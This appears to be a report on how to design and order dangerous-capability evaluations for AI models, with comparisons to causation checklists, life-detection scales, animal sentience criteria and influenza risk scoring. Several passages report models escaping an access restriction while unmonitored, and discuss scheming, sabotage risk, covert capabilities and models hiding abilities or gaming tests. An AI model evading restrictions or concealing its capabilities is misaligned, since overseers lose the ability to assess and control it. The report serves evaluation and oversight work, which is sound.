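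| Ability tested | Result | Chance of this result | New probability of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Present | 90% | 20% |
| First | Absent | 10% | 0% |
| Second | Present | 20% | 90% |
| Second | Absent | 80% | 0% |

Testing the first ability will probably only raise the estimate from 18 to 20 per cent, while testing the second will either lower it to zero or raise it to 90 per cent. On average, the first test changes the estimate by 3.6 percentage points and the second by 28.8, so evaluators should start with the ability that the model is less likely to have. Bottleneck analysis, which Rodriguez and colleagues used for cyberattacks, can suggest which ability that is, although models may commonly have abilities that are rare among people.

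Cost can reverse the order. If evaluators stop as soon as they find a missing ability, they will spend least on average by ranking the tests according to this ratio, highest first:

chance that the ability is absent ÷ cost of the test

The second ability is eight times as likely to be absent as the first, so its test should come first unless it costs more than eight times as much. Suppose testing the first ability takes a $5,000 set of questions and testing the second takes a $500,000 laboratory trial. Starting with the trial would cost $501,000 on average, because the model would pass it one time in five and the evaluators would then need the questions too. Starting with the questions would cost $455,000 on average, because the model would fail them one time in ten and the trial would then be unnecessary. A cheap test can therefore be worth running first even if the model will probably pass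 it.

Evaluators should give extra weight to abilities that several threats require, since one missing ability can rule out all of those threats. If four threats require long autonomous work and there is a 30 per cent chance that a model cannot work this way, testing for it will rule out 1.2 threats on average. Testing for a specialised skill that only one threat requires will rule out an average of 0.8 threats if the model has an 80 per cent chance of lacking the skill. If both tests take the same resources, the test of autonomous work should come first. But if the chance that the model cannot work this way falls to 10 per cent, that test will rule out only 0.4 threats on average and should come second. As agents improve, evaluators should spend less of their effort on general abilities and more on the specialised skills that models still lack.

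Counting threats gives them all equal weight. Evaluators could weight each one by the harm it might do and by how long its safeguards would take to build. They should also consider whether a result could change anyone's decision. OpenAI, for example, has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Under such a policy, a result that raises the probability of crossing from 18 to 20 per cent would not change the decision, but convincing evidence that a model lacks the capability could spare the company an expensive safeguard.

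Real tests are imperfect, so failing one rarely brings the probability to zero. Suppose a model that has the second ability fails the test for it 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because of poor elicitation. After a failed test, the chance that the model has the ability is 0.06 ÷ 0.86, or about 7 per cent, and the probability of the threat falls from 18 to about 6 per cent. The abilities may also not be independent. If both depend on general ability, finding one makes the other more likely, so a positive result on the first test would raise the probability of the second ability above 20 per cent.

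Under Meta's 2025 framework, evaluators first checked whether a model was good enough at all the abilities that a threat scenario required. They tested whether it could make the whole scenario possible only if it passed this check. Under its current, looser framework, Meta monitors these abilities during development and uses them to decide when to run further tests. For instance, it would typically assess cybersecurity risks once a model's coding ability reaches a certain level.

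### Limit evals

Karnofsky wanted evaluators to design a "limit eval" before cheaper tests. This is the hardest test of a dangerous capability that someone could, in principle, run within about a year. For the first of his tripwires, people without relevant expertise would use a model to work through safe laboratory tasks about as difficult as making a weapon, and evaluators would compare their results with those of people who didn't have the model. The 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came close to this, but it didn't cover obtaining materials or releasing a weapon.

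Karnofsky suggests different tests for the other tripwires. Hackers as skilled as those working for a moderately resourced state could use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. Professional campaigners could try to use it to lower the cost of changing a vote, and evaluators could compare the result with published figures for canvassing and television advertising. For advanced weapons, he cites an American precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

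Such tests are too slow and expensive to run on every model, but they give the cheaper tests something to aim at. An evaluator can argue as follows:

1. A model with the dangerous capability would pass the limit eval.
2. A model has to be able to pass the cheap test to pass the limit eval.
3. This model can't pass the cheap test, even with good elicitation.
4. Therefore, it probably lacks the dangerous capability.

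Most quick tests are vulnerable at the second step. A model that does badly on written questions about laboratory methods might still be good at diagnosing a novice's mistakes from photographs. The hardest of Apollo Research's scheming precursors probably failed at this step too, because they demanded insights that scheming doesn't require. Evaluators can check the step by giving the same models both the quick test and the limit eval. If any model fails the quick test but passes the limit eval, the quick test isn't measuring a prerequisite. OpenAI's framework similarly provides for quick tests that keep up with frequent releases and occasional deeper studies to validate them.

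Limit evals also fit Apollo Research's advice to test the target directly where possible. A model that passes one might still be unable to cause the harm in messier real-world conditions. Karnofsky argues that evaluators would have no practical way to find out, and should assume a strong possibility that it can. AISI's hardest simulated network is roughly a limit eval for hacking. Two models have now broken into it in every completed run, so it can no longer provide reassurance about models as capable as those two.

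### Screening by general ability

A developer far behind the leading companies may not need any of these specialised tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that such developers can adapt, lets them begin with cheap screens. A developer can treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions:

- It scores below set levels on common tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The template suggests levels somewhat below the best models of early 2024.
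- It scores well below those models and human experts on cheap tests related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research.
- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any of these conditions, the developer has to start fuller tests and adopt safeguards that match the results. It repeats these tests at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective computing power of the last one tested. The template leaves the exact scores blank but gives reference points. For example, the average expert scored about 38 per cent on BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, and OpenAI's o1 scored 33 per cent.

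In the general screen, evaluators compare a model with a generally stronger one that they have tested thoroughly. If they found that the stronger model lacks a dangerous capability, the weaker one probably lacks it too, because scores on different tests tend to rise together. The exception is a model that is unusually good at one dangerous skill, and the other two conditions give some protection against that.

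The comparison also requires a reference model that lacks the capability. A developer could raise the threshold as AI improves, but only to the level of the strongest model that evaluators have found to be safe. OpenAI's Astra models are clearly above that level for hacking. Fewer and fewer new models will fall below thresholds based on models from early 2024, since even developers behind the leaders keep improving their models. A model above the threshold is not necessarily dangerous, but its developer can no longer use this comparison to argue that it is safe.

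Leading companies use screens in a similar one-sided way. OpenAI's framework for regulators states that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't show it has. When a model passes, the company looks at further evidence, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help from it and more expensive tests by outside organisations.

### The case for controlling what models can reach

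Stix and colleagues think capability tests are not yet a good basis for decisions about loss of control. Ideally, they would base these decisions on a model's capabilities and propensities, but researchers disagree about which ones loss of control requires. They also disagree about the parts of each capability, such as whether a system must be able to copy itself before it can survive on its own. Nobody can say how much of each capability would be dangerous, or how several moderate abilities might add up. A year earlier, two of the team, Stix and Pistillo, had proposed reporting precursors early.

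The threat models lack detail. Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in the literature, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate how severe and lasting the harm would be. An evaluator can't derive a reliable list of prerequisites from a scenario that doesn't specify what happens.

Stix and colleagues recommend that decision-makers concentrate on three things they can control without settling these questions. The first is deployment context, meaning what a system is for and where it operates. Transcribing old documents for an army is much less risky than helping to select targets. They say a failure could be especially severe in critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research, and they would rule out some uses altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

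Stix and colleagues next distinguish affordances from permissions. For example, a system might have the means to open a social media site and read posts but no permission to publish any. They advise the people in charge to ask whether the task requires each affordance and what else the system could do with it, and then to grant only the permissions the task needs. They also advise considering whether a future system might manipulate its users into granting more permissions.

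This approach is practical because a hospital or ministry can decide today that a system doesn't need to send emails, even if nobody knows how well the system can plan. But it doesn't remove the need for capability tests, because how well a restriction works depends on what the model can do. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got around a restriction on internet access. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

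Stix and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They think advanced systems may find ways around such restrictions, and they expect companies and governments to want to loosen the restrictions as models become more useful. They call their approach complementary to work on capabilities, which seems right. Restricting access is most valuable when nobody is sure what a model can do, but someone still has to test whether the model can get around the restrictions.

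### When models pass the early tests

The question a developer most needs to answer can change within weeks, as it did with OpenAI's Astra model. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI would then have learned little from further hacking tests about whether Astra was safe to release. It needed to know whether its safeguards would work.

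These safeguards take a lot of time and computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. Its new monitoring checks the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This adds about 20 per cent to the computing power required. Karnofsky's second criterion was meant for safeguards like these, which a developer can't easily add at the last minute.

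Once a developer can no longer argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, tests of the model's inclinations and the developer's safeguards should get higher priority. For loss of control, the leading companies had not quite reached that point by mid-2026. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's rating had risen to "low" by its August 2026 report.

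METR's reviewers agreed in October 2026 that the risk had been low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities. If they are right, the rating could be outdated as soon as a more capable model appears, even if its inclinations are no worse and the safeguards haven't changed.

Evaluators can use the review to decide what to test next. The most urgent capability tests are for abilities whose absence keeps the risk low. In Anthropic's August argument, these include strong covert capabilities. Evaluators also need to start testing monitoring and alignment before models gain those abilities, because a developer will have to rely on both once it can no longer argue that its models' limits keep the risk low.

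## Checklists in epidemiology, astrobiology and animal sentience research

A missing ability rules out a danger only if the ability is a prerequisite for it. Many items on lists of dangerous abilities may just be indicators, which make a conclusion more or less likely but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Fever is only an indicator of flu, because some people with flu have no fever and many people with a fever have something else. The flu virus is a prerequisite, since nobody can have flu without it.

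In terms of probability, a prerequisite is always present when the target is:

P(item | target) = 1

An indicator only has to be more common with the target than without it:

P(item | target) > P(item | no target)

If a prerequisite is absent, the target cannot be present, whereas the absence of an indicator only makes the target less likely. Finding a prerequisite or an indicator is strong evidence of the target only if it rarely occurs without the target. Lungs are a prerequisite for pneumonia, but finding them in a patient is no evidence of pneumonia, because everyone has them.

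Epidemiologists, astrobiologists and animal sentience researchers also have to judge whether something they can't observe directly is present, such as a cause of disease, life on another planet or an animal's pain. Their best-known checklists consist mostly of indicators.

### Hill's nine viewpoints

Austin Bradford Hill was a British medical statistician who helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer. In a lecture to doctors, Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, asked when a statistical association between an illness and something in people's surroundings justifies the conclusion that one causes the other. He suggested nine things to consider:

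1. Strength: how much more common is the disease among exposed people?
2. Consistency: have different researchers found the association in different places and by different methods?
3. Specificity: is it limited to particular people and particular diseases?
4. Temporality: did the exposure come before the disease?
5. Biological gradient: does more exposure go with more disease?
6. Plausibility: does current biology suggest how the exposure could cause the disease?
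7. Coherence: does a causal explanation fit the known facts about the disease?
8. Experiment: does the disease become less common when people remove the suspected cause?
9. Analogy: does something similar have a similar effect?

The link between smoking and lung cancer scores well on strength and gradient. Each year, lung cancer killed 0.07 of every 1,000 doctors who didn't smoke, 0.57 of those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 of those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 of those who smoked 25 or more. The smokers' rates were about 8, 20 and 32 times the non-smokers'. Hill argued that any other cause would have to be so closely tied to smoking, and to the amount smoked, that researchers should be able to find it easily. He thought the case was harder to make for coronary thrombosis, where smokers' death rate was at most double that of non-smokers, because diet or lack of exercise might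 explain a difference of that size.

The association was also consistent, since an American government committee had found it in 29 studies that asked patients about their past habits and in 7 that followed people over time. The follow-up studies also help with temporality, because researchers record who smokes before anyone dies. The association was coherent with other evidence too. Both smoking and lung cancer had increased over the previous generation, and laboratory workers had isolated substances from cigarette smoke that caused skin cancer in animals.

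Specificity was the weak point, because critics said smokers had higher death rates from many diseases. Hill disputed this, but added that even if other causes of death were 10 to 50 per cent more common among smokers, lung cancer was 900 to 1,000 per cent more common.

Hill gave no rule for adding up the answers. He warned that none of the nine viewpoints could prove or disprove causation, and that "none can be required as a sine qua non". He wanted researchers to use them to decide whether any other explanation fitted the facts at least as well as cause and effect.

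A case can be convincing even when much of the evidence is missing, as in Hill's example of a Welsh nickel refinery. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer in ten years, compared with one expected from national death rates. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected fraction of one. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, animal experiments had not supported the link until recently, and Hill knew of no similar study. He still thought hardly anyone would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave hazard.

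Later researchers have sometimes made Hill's warning less strict. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, which applies his viewpoints to a current question, says he made an exception for temporality, but his lecture contains no such exception. Temporal order is a prerequisite for causation, which makes the exception tempting, but evidence of that order can be missing even when the cause did come first. Similarly, a model may have a required skill that no test has yet shown.

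Hill also thought that the amount of evidence needed should depend on how much the action would burden people. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence and replace a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes.

The main criticism of the list, made by Phillips and Goodman (2004) in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, is that teachers usually present it as a checklist, without any method for deciding whether to tick an item or how to reach a verdict. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* adds that some of the items may be of little practical help, because applying them requires many further assumptions about other causes. The first criticism only partly applies to Hill's lecture, since he never offered a checklist and did say what question the items should help to answer.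 But two experts could consider all nine viewpoints, agree on every fact and still disagree about whether another explanation is better.

### The ladder and the confidence scale

NASA has not tried to detect living organisms directly on another world since its Viking missions to Mars in the 1970s. To help plan future attempts, its scientists and their colleagues published a "ladder" of 15 possible signs of life in 2018. NASA's *Life Detection Ladder* groups them into rungs, from the strongest evidence to the weakest:

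1. Darwinian evolution
2. growth and reproduction
3. metabolism
4. molecules and structures that perform a function, such as DNA
5. possible components of biological molecules, such as amino acids
6. possible by-products of metabolism
7. textures that organisms may have shaped
8. habitable conditions, such as liquid water and a source of energy

The stronger signs of life are generally harder to measure, and observing evolution is impractical for any mission. Finding DNA would leave almost no doubt about life, but DNA breaks down in water, alien life might not use it, and a spacecraft could accidentally carry it from Earth. Amino acids would probably be more useful to a mission, but they also form without life. NASA calls the order rough and subjective and gives no formula for combining the signs. Scientists use the ladder mainly to choose what to measure, and they accept life as an explanation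 only as a last resort. A newer catalogue, the *Life Detection Knowledge Base* (2025), rates each possible sign by how likely it is to produce a false positive or a false negative.

The later confidence scale is for judging claims after someone has made a discovery. Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021), in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth*, wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened with a Martian meteorite called ALH84001. In 1996, researchers announced that several of its features together were evidence of ancient life, although each could have another explanation. Other scientists then developed a non-biological explanation for the whole set, and most now think the features are probably not signs of life. The public saw a claim and a refutation, even though the dispute had taught scientists a lot about what counts as evidence. The scale replaces "life"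 or "not life" with seven levels:

1. Scientists detect a signal that life is known to produce.
2. They rule out contamination.
3. They show or predict that life could produce the signal in that environment.
4. They show that all known non-biological sources are implausible there.
5. They detect another, independent signal of life.
6. New observations rule out the alternative explanations that other scientists proposed after the announcement.
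7. Follow-up observations find other behaviour that life there should show.

A claim must pass each level in turn and can move back down if, for instance, someone later discovers contamination. Green and colleagues put the meteorite at level 3.

*Life on the Edge* (Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne, 2025) works through a newer dispute, over phosphine on Venus. No known process on Earth makes this gas without life, and astronomers reported finding it in the Venusian atmosphere (level 1). Others questioned the detection, but later observations seem to support it, so Arthur and colleagues cautiously accept level 2. The claim meets level 3, which requires only that life be possible, because researchers have described how microbes might survive in the atmosphere and produce phosphine. Researchers have also examined many other sources, including geothermal processes and atmospheric chemistry, and found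 few if any plausible ones, so the claim arguably passes level 4. It goes no further because nobody has found an independent second signal.

Four levels out of seven doesn't make life on Venus more likely than not. The planet is extremely hot and dry, so life there was very improbable to begin with, and an unknown chemical process may still be a better explanation than microbes. Level 2 can also mislead people, and Arthur and colleagues warn against confusing a small probability of error with a high probability of life. In 2025, a team reported possible dimethyl sulphide, another gas that life makes, on the planet K2-18b and gave the probability that the signal was an experimental error. Other scientists contested the signal, and some found ways for the gas to form without life.

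Arthur and colleagues also explain why level 5 requires an independent signal. The chance that a lifeless planet shows two signs is:

P(both signs | no life) = P(first sign | no life) × P(second sign | first sign, no life)

If the first sign is oxygen and the second is ozone, the last factor is large, because ozone forms readily from oxygen. A large, complex polymer would be much less likely than ozone to appear for the same reason as the oxygen. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 planet in 100 has life, inhabited planets always show every sign, and each sign appears on 10 per cent of lifeless planets.

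| Signs found | Lifeless planets that show them | Probability of life |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 9% |
| Two that usually occur together | 9% | 10% |
| Two independent ones | 1% | 50% |

High scores on separate AI tests overlap in the same way when they all reflect general ability.

The scale can be criticised for compressing many kinds of evidence into one number. Green and colleagues themselves asked whether scientists need more than one dimension, and described the scale as a way to begin a discussion. A committee of the US National Academies later found this scale and others useful, but expected that getting everyone to adopt the same one would be difficult. Arthur and colleagues also note that the levels are not equally demanding. Imaginative modellers can probably always think of some form of life that would produce a signal, so levels 3 and 7 add less confidence than levels 4 to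 6, which rule out other explanations or add independent evidence.

### Pain in crabs

The British government commissioned a review of whether animal welfare law should protect cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs and shrimps. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, define sentience as the capacity to have feelings, and they concentrated on pain and distress. Similarities to the human brain are good evidence of feelings in other mammals, but the brains of these animals are too different for that comparison to settle the question. The team therefore combined evidence about anatomy with evidence about behaviour, using eight criteria:

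1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that detect harmful stimuli such as extreme heat.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or similar chemicals in its own body change its response to harm as they would if they affected pain.
5. It weighs a threat against a possible reward.
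6. It protects the injured part of its body in flexible ways, such as by rubbing or guarding it.
7. It learns to associate harm with something neutral, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it shows that it values painkillers or anaesthetics, for example by seeking them out.

The team read more than 300 studies and gave each group of animals a confidence level for each criterion. They counted the criteria that a group met with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight count as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong evidence, three or four as substantial evidence, and two as some evidence. When a group meets one or none, its sentience is rated unlikely if good studies have shown that it fails the others, and unknown if they haven't.

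True crabs met five of the criteria. Confidence that they have nociceptors was high, though the evidence was indirect and came partly from nociceptors in insects and related genes in crabs. Confidence that they have integrative brain regions was very high. Some of the evidence that drugs affect their response to harm came from experiments in which morphine reduced crabs' defensive reactions to electric shocks, but the drug may have made the crabs less responsive in general, and it left crabs of another species limp.

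For self-protection, the team relied on five studies, none of them fully convincing alone. In one, crabs with an irritant injected into a claw rubbed that claw and avoided walking on it, so the other claw touched the ground about four times as often as the injected one. The best evidence of learning was that crabs shocked in a lit chamber took longer to re-enter the chamber a day later than crabs given the same shocks in the dark. In a harder test, 36 of 66 crabs chose the shelter where they hadn't been shocked, which could easily be chance. Birch and colleagues didn't treat this result as strong evidence that crabs can't learn to avoid harm.

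The crabs fell short on the other three criteria because evidence was lacking. For instance, nobody had traced the pathways from their nociceptors to the brain or found that injured crabs value painkillers. The team had no high-confidence finding that any animal in the review failed a criterion.

Farmed shrimps of the penaeid family met only one criterion with high confidence, because hardly anyone had studied them. Birch and colleagues still recommended protecting all decapods, pointing out that the law already protects untested mammals based on studies of laboratory rats and other species. The number of criteria met is therefore a rule of thumb for weighing evidence and doesn't decide what the law should be. The government accepted the recommendation in November 2021, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021).

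Birch and colleagues accept that it will always be conceivable for an animal to meet all eight criteria without feeling anything, but they argue that certainty is too much to demand when animals may be suffering. They also argue that the criteria are neither too strict nor too lenient, because rats meet all of them while jellyfish and sea anemones don't convincingly meet any. This comparison is reassuring, but it shows only that the list gives the expected answer in easy cases.

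Counting the criteria an animal meets gives each one equal weight, although Birch and colleagues say that the last criterion is compelling by itself and the first is weak. They rejected numerical weights as partly arbitrary, but equal weighting is also a choice, and not an obviously better one. In the foreword, the psychologist Nicola Clayton wonders whether animals that meet criterion 4 also tend to meet criterion 8, since both concern painkillers. If they do, the count includes overlapping evidence twice.

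### Consciousness in AI systems

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues including Birch, applied a similar method to AI. It listed 14 "indicator properties" drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. Four come from global workspace theory, which holds that a mind is conscious of information when many specialised processes can use it at once. These four are having several specialised modules, a shared workspace with limited capacity, a way to send the workspace's contents to every module, and a form of attention that lets the system consult the modules in turn during complex tasks. The other ten include feedback loops in perception, monitoring of the system's own perceptions, a model of its own attention, and learning to pursue goals.

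Butlin and colleagues set no passing score, but held that a system with more of the properties is a better candidate for consciousness. They judged that no system at the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building a system with these properties. A shorter 2025 journal version presents the properties as reasons to raise or lower one's estimate that a system is conscious.

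The most basic objection is that consciousness may require a living body, in which case a computer could have all 14 properties and feel nothing. Butlin and colleagues answer this only partly, by adopting the working hypothesis that the right computations are enough for consciousness. They chose it because several leading theories are compatible with it and it gives researchers something to investigate.

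Each theory of consciousness treats certain properties as necessary, but nobody knows which theory is right. Someone unsure which theory to believe can therefore treat these properties only as indicators, even though they are prerequisites within a theory. Similarly, the prerequisites in a threat model are only indicators of a dangerous capability, because the threat model may leave out a route.

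Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could cause some harm. They believe that 15 per cent of models that could cause it would lack a particular ability and use another route, and that 60 per cent of models that couldn't cause it would also lack the ability. If they establish that this model lacks the ability, the chance that it could cause the harm falls to 0.03 ÷ 0.51, or about 6 per cent. If they had been certain that every route required the ability, the chance would have fallen to zero.

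### How component lists differ

In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) compares AI risk with epidemiology, noting that doctors could act on the link between smoking and cancer decades before anyone understood the molecular mechanism. Tempest-Walters proposes recording, in a standard form, how professionals use AI advice, then looking for patterns that predict bad outcomes, without needing to understand the model's internals. So far, Tempest-Walters has tested only whether an AI judge gives consistent scores on a small set of cases, and has left the link to outcomes for later work.

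That comparison concerns monitoring AI systems in use. Hill, Green, Birch and their colleagues did not design their lists for dangerous AI capabilities, so the comparison in the table below is this report's interpretation.

| List | Are the items required? | How they combine | What a missing item means | Can the subject game the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill's viewpoints | No | Judgement about other explanations | A weaker case, sometimes only slightly | No |
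| Confidence scale | For the claim, not for life itself | In order | The claim goes no higher | No |
| Sentience criteria | No | A count, then judgement | Usually too little research | Very unlikely |
| Consciousness indicators | By some theories | More is stronger evidence | Evidence against, if the theory is right | Behaviour yes, internal structure less easily |
| Dangerous components | Some are | Weakest link, product or judgement | No danger by any route that requires it, if the model truly lacks it | Yes |

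The same test results can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the items on the list are prerequisites or indicators. Suppose a model passes four of five tests. If the fifth ability is a prerequisite and the model really lacks it, the model can't carry out the harm. If all five are indicators, four passes may be strong evidence that it can. Evaluators should therefore decide which items are prerequisites before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer that wants to release a model could claim that whichever ability the model failed to show is a prerequisite.

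Evaluators could also borrow Birch and colleagues' distinction between an item that is absent and one that nobody has shown to be present. A low score on a capability test can mean either. Evaluators could record "absent" only when serious attempts to elicit the capability have failed, and "not established" otherwise, much as Uuk and colleagues reserved the label "speculative" for properties with inadequate or conflicting evidence. Health agencies use numerical weights to score influenza viruses, but evaluators who adopted such weights would still need this distinction.

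The rats and jellyfish suggest another check. Evaluators could give a set of component tests to systems that clearly can do a harmless counterpart of the whole task and to systems that clearly can't. If the tests don't separate the two groups, they are unlikely to work on harder cases.

The lists also reflect different views about which mistakes are worse. Green and colleagues distinguish "stringent" measurements, which avoid false positives, from "inclusive" ones, which avoid false negatives. Arthur and colleagues favour stringent signs of life on planets around other stars, because there are many planets to search and one confirmed discovery would be enough. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have more reason to favour inclusive tests, since a missed danger can do great harm. If they ruled out every innocent explanation for a high score before concluding that a model is dangerous, their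 warning would often come too late. Hill's approach of requiring stronger evidence for more burdensome actions suits them better.

The older checklists help least with gaming, because a planet can't change its atmosphere to mislead astronomers and a crab doesn't know which behaviours scientists are looking for. AI models, however, learn from text that may include the criteria, and developers can train them to do well on particular tests. Butlin and colleagues therefore based their indicators mainly on how a system works, since a model trained to imitate people can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

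The main worry with consciousness is that a model will seem conscious when it isn't, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities also have to worry that a model will hide what it can do. A model's design is less useful for judging capabilities than for judging consciousness, because models with the same design can learn very different skills in training. Until researchers can reliably read skills from a model's internal activity, evaluators will have to rely mostly on its behaviour.

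## How health agencies score influenza viruses before a pandemic

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives each item on its influenza checklist a numerical weight, whereas Hill left researchers to weigh his nine viewpoints themselves. Like evaluators of AI models, CDC has to rank hazards by their parts before they cause a disaster.

The checklist was a response to the 2009 flu pandemic. Harrington, Kackos and Webby (2021), in *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness*, recall that much attention was on H5N1, a bird flu virus, when an H1N1 virus caused the pandemic. CDC created the checklist in 2010 to compare flu viruses in a standard way and decide where to spend limited money and time.

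### Two questions and ten elements

CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* covers influenza A viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. It asks two questions about each virus. "Emergence" is the risk that the virus could come to spread continually from person to person. "Impact" is the risk of serious harm to public health if it did. Experts answer both questions by scoring the same ten elements, which fall into three groups:

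- Properties of the virus: genomic analysis, receptor binding (which hosts and tissues the virus is best suited to infecting), transmission in animal models, and antiviral treatment options.
- Attributes of the population: population immunity, disease severity, and antigenic relatedness (how similar the virus is to those in existing vaccines).
- Ecology and epidemiology: global distribution in animals, infections in animals, and human infections.

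Each element gets a score from 1 to 10, and a higher score always means more risk. Scores below 4 are low, 4.0 to 7.9 moderate, and 8 or more high. The result for each question is a weighted average of the ten scores.

Trock, Burke and Cox (2015), in *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk*, explain where the weights come from. CDC asked 29 experts how important each element was to each question. For emergence, 27 of them called human infections "most important". For impact, disease severity came first. A formula then turned each element's rank, k, into a weight:

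weight = (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/10) ÷ 10

The first element gets 29.3 per cent of the total weight, the second 19.3 per cent and the last 1 per cent. The experts only had to agree on an order, which is much easier than agreeing on percentages. But the first element always counts about one and a half times as much as the second, even if the experts think it is far more important.

### Scoring H5N1

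In June 2024, soon after H5N1 had begun to spread from dairy cattle to farm workers, experts from CDC and five other federal bodies scored a virus from a patient in Texas. CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) Virus Report* (2024) gives these results:

| Element | Score | Weight for emergence | Weight for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections | 4.75 | 29.3% | 14.3% |
| Transmission in animal models | 7.00 | 19.3% | 3.4% |
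| Receptor binding | 3.00 | 14.3% | 6.5% |
| Population immunity | 9.14 | 11.0% | 19.3% |
| Infections in animals | 7.00 | 8.5% | 1.0% |
| Genomic analysis | 6.50 | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Antigenic relatedness | 4.71 | 4.8% | 8.5% |
| Global distribution in animals | 6.17 | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Disease severity | 6.71 | 2.1% | 29.3% |
| Antiviral treatment options | 3.40 | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Weighted average | | 5.79 | 6.12 |

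The highest score was for population immunity, because hardly anyone had antibodies against the virus. The lowest was for receptor binding, because the virus was still much better suited to infecting birds than people. Both averages are moderate. Compared with 15 other viruses, this one came sixth for emergence and seventh for impact.

The experts disagreed most about transmission in animal models and global distribution. CDC therefore recalculated the averages with the lowest and highest scores that anyone had given for those two elements, and the virus stayed in the moderate category. This result was guaranteed, because even the lowest or highest possible scores for both elements would have kept the emergence score between about 4.5 and 6.5.

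A weighted average treats every element as an indicator, so no single low score can rule out a danger. If receptor binding had scored 1, the minimum, the emergence score would have fallen only from 5.79 to 5.50. Under the weakest-link rule, the virus's poor fit with human cells might have been enough to rule out the danger. The weighted average suits CDC's purpose because a virus can evolve a trait that it lacks today. An AI evaluator who wants to know what an existing model can do should use the weakest-link rule for prerequisites. A weighted average is better for judging which dangers the next few generations of models might bring.

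### How the weights change the ranking

Trock and colleagues also published scores for an H5N1 virus from 2004 and a variant H3N2 virus from 2011, a type that people mostly catch from pigs. Each virus has one set of ten scores, but the order depends on the weights:

| Weights | H5N1 (2004) | Variant H3N2 (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | 5.18 | 6.55 |
| Impact | 6.60 | 5.42 |
| All equal | 5.64 | 6.48 |

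The H3N2 virus spread much better between laboratory animals, which counts heavily towards emergence. H5N1 caused more severe disease and fewer people were immune to it, which counts heavily towards impact. If the weights were equal, as in the count of sentience criteria, the H3N2 virus would rank first. CDC plots emergence against impact instead of combining them, so officials with one vaccine budget still have to decide whether a likelier pandemic is worse than a deadlier one.

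### The World Health Organization's version

The World Health Organization (WHO) based its *Tool for Influenza Pandemic Risk Assessment (TIPRA)* on CDC's tool and introduced it in 2016. *Pandemic risk characterisation of zoonotic influenza A viruses* (Yamaji, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Experts from flu laboratories and from international food and animal health organisations score only seven elements for likelihood and five for impact, so the top ones count for more than in CDC's tool. Human infections make up 37 per cent of the likelihood score, and disease severity makes up 46 per cent of the impact score. The experts score population immunity separately for likelihood and impact, then discuss all their scores in a teleconference and can revise them.

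Six of the seven viruses that both agencies had assessed got similar results. The exception was a family of H1 viruses found in pigs. One of them topped CDC's list of 27 viruses in May 2025, according to the Avian Flu Diary blog post *CDC Adds 2 New H5N1 Viruses to Their IRAT List* (2025). WHO's experts had ranked the family fourth for likelihood and eighth for impact among 11 assessments.

The agencies also differed over the H5N1 virus in cattle. WHO's *Risk Assessment Report using TIPRA* (2025) gives it 5.62 for likelihood, close to CDC's 5.79, but only 4.25 for impact, compared with CDC's 6.12. The two panels must have scored the individual elements differently, because applying WHO's weights to CDC's scores would raise CDC's impact score to about 6.7 and widen the gap. WHO's panel finished in October 2024, so it may have considered a larger number of mild cases.

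### The track record

No flu pandemic has happened since CDC created its tool, so nobody can check whether high-scoring viruses are more likely to cause one. Both agencies say their tools don't predict the next pandemic.

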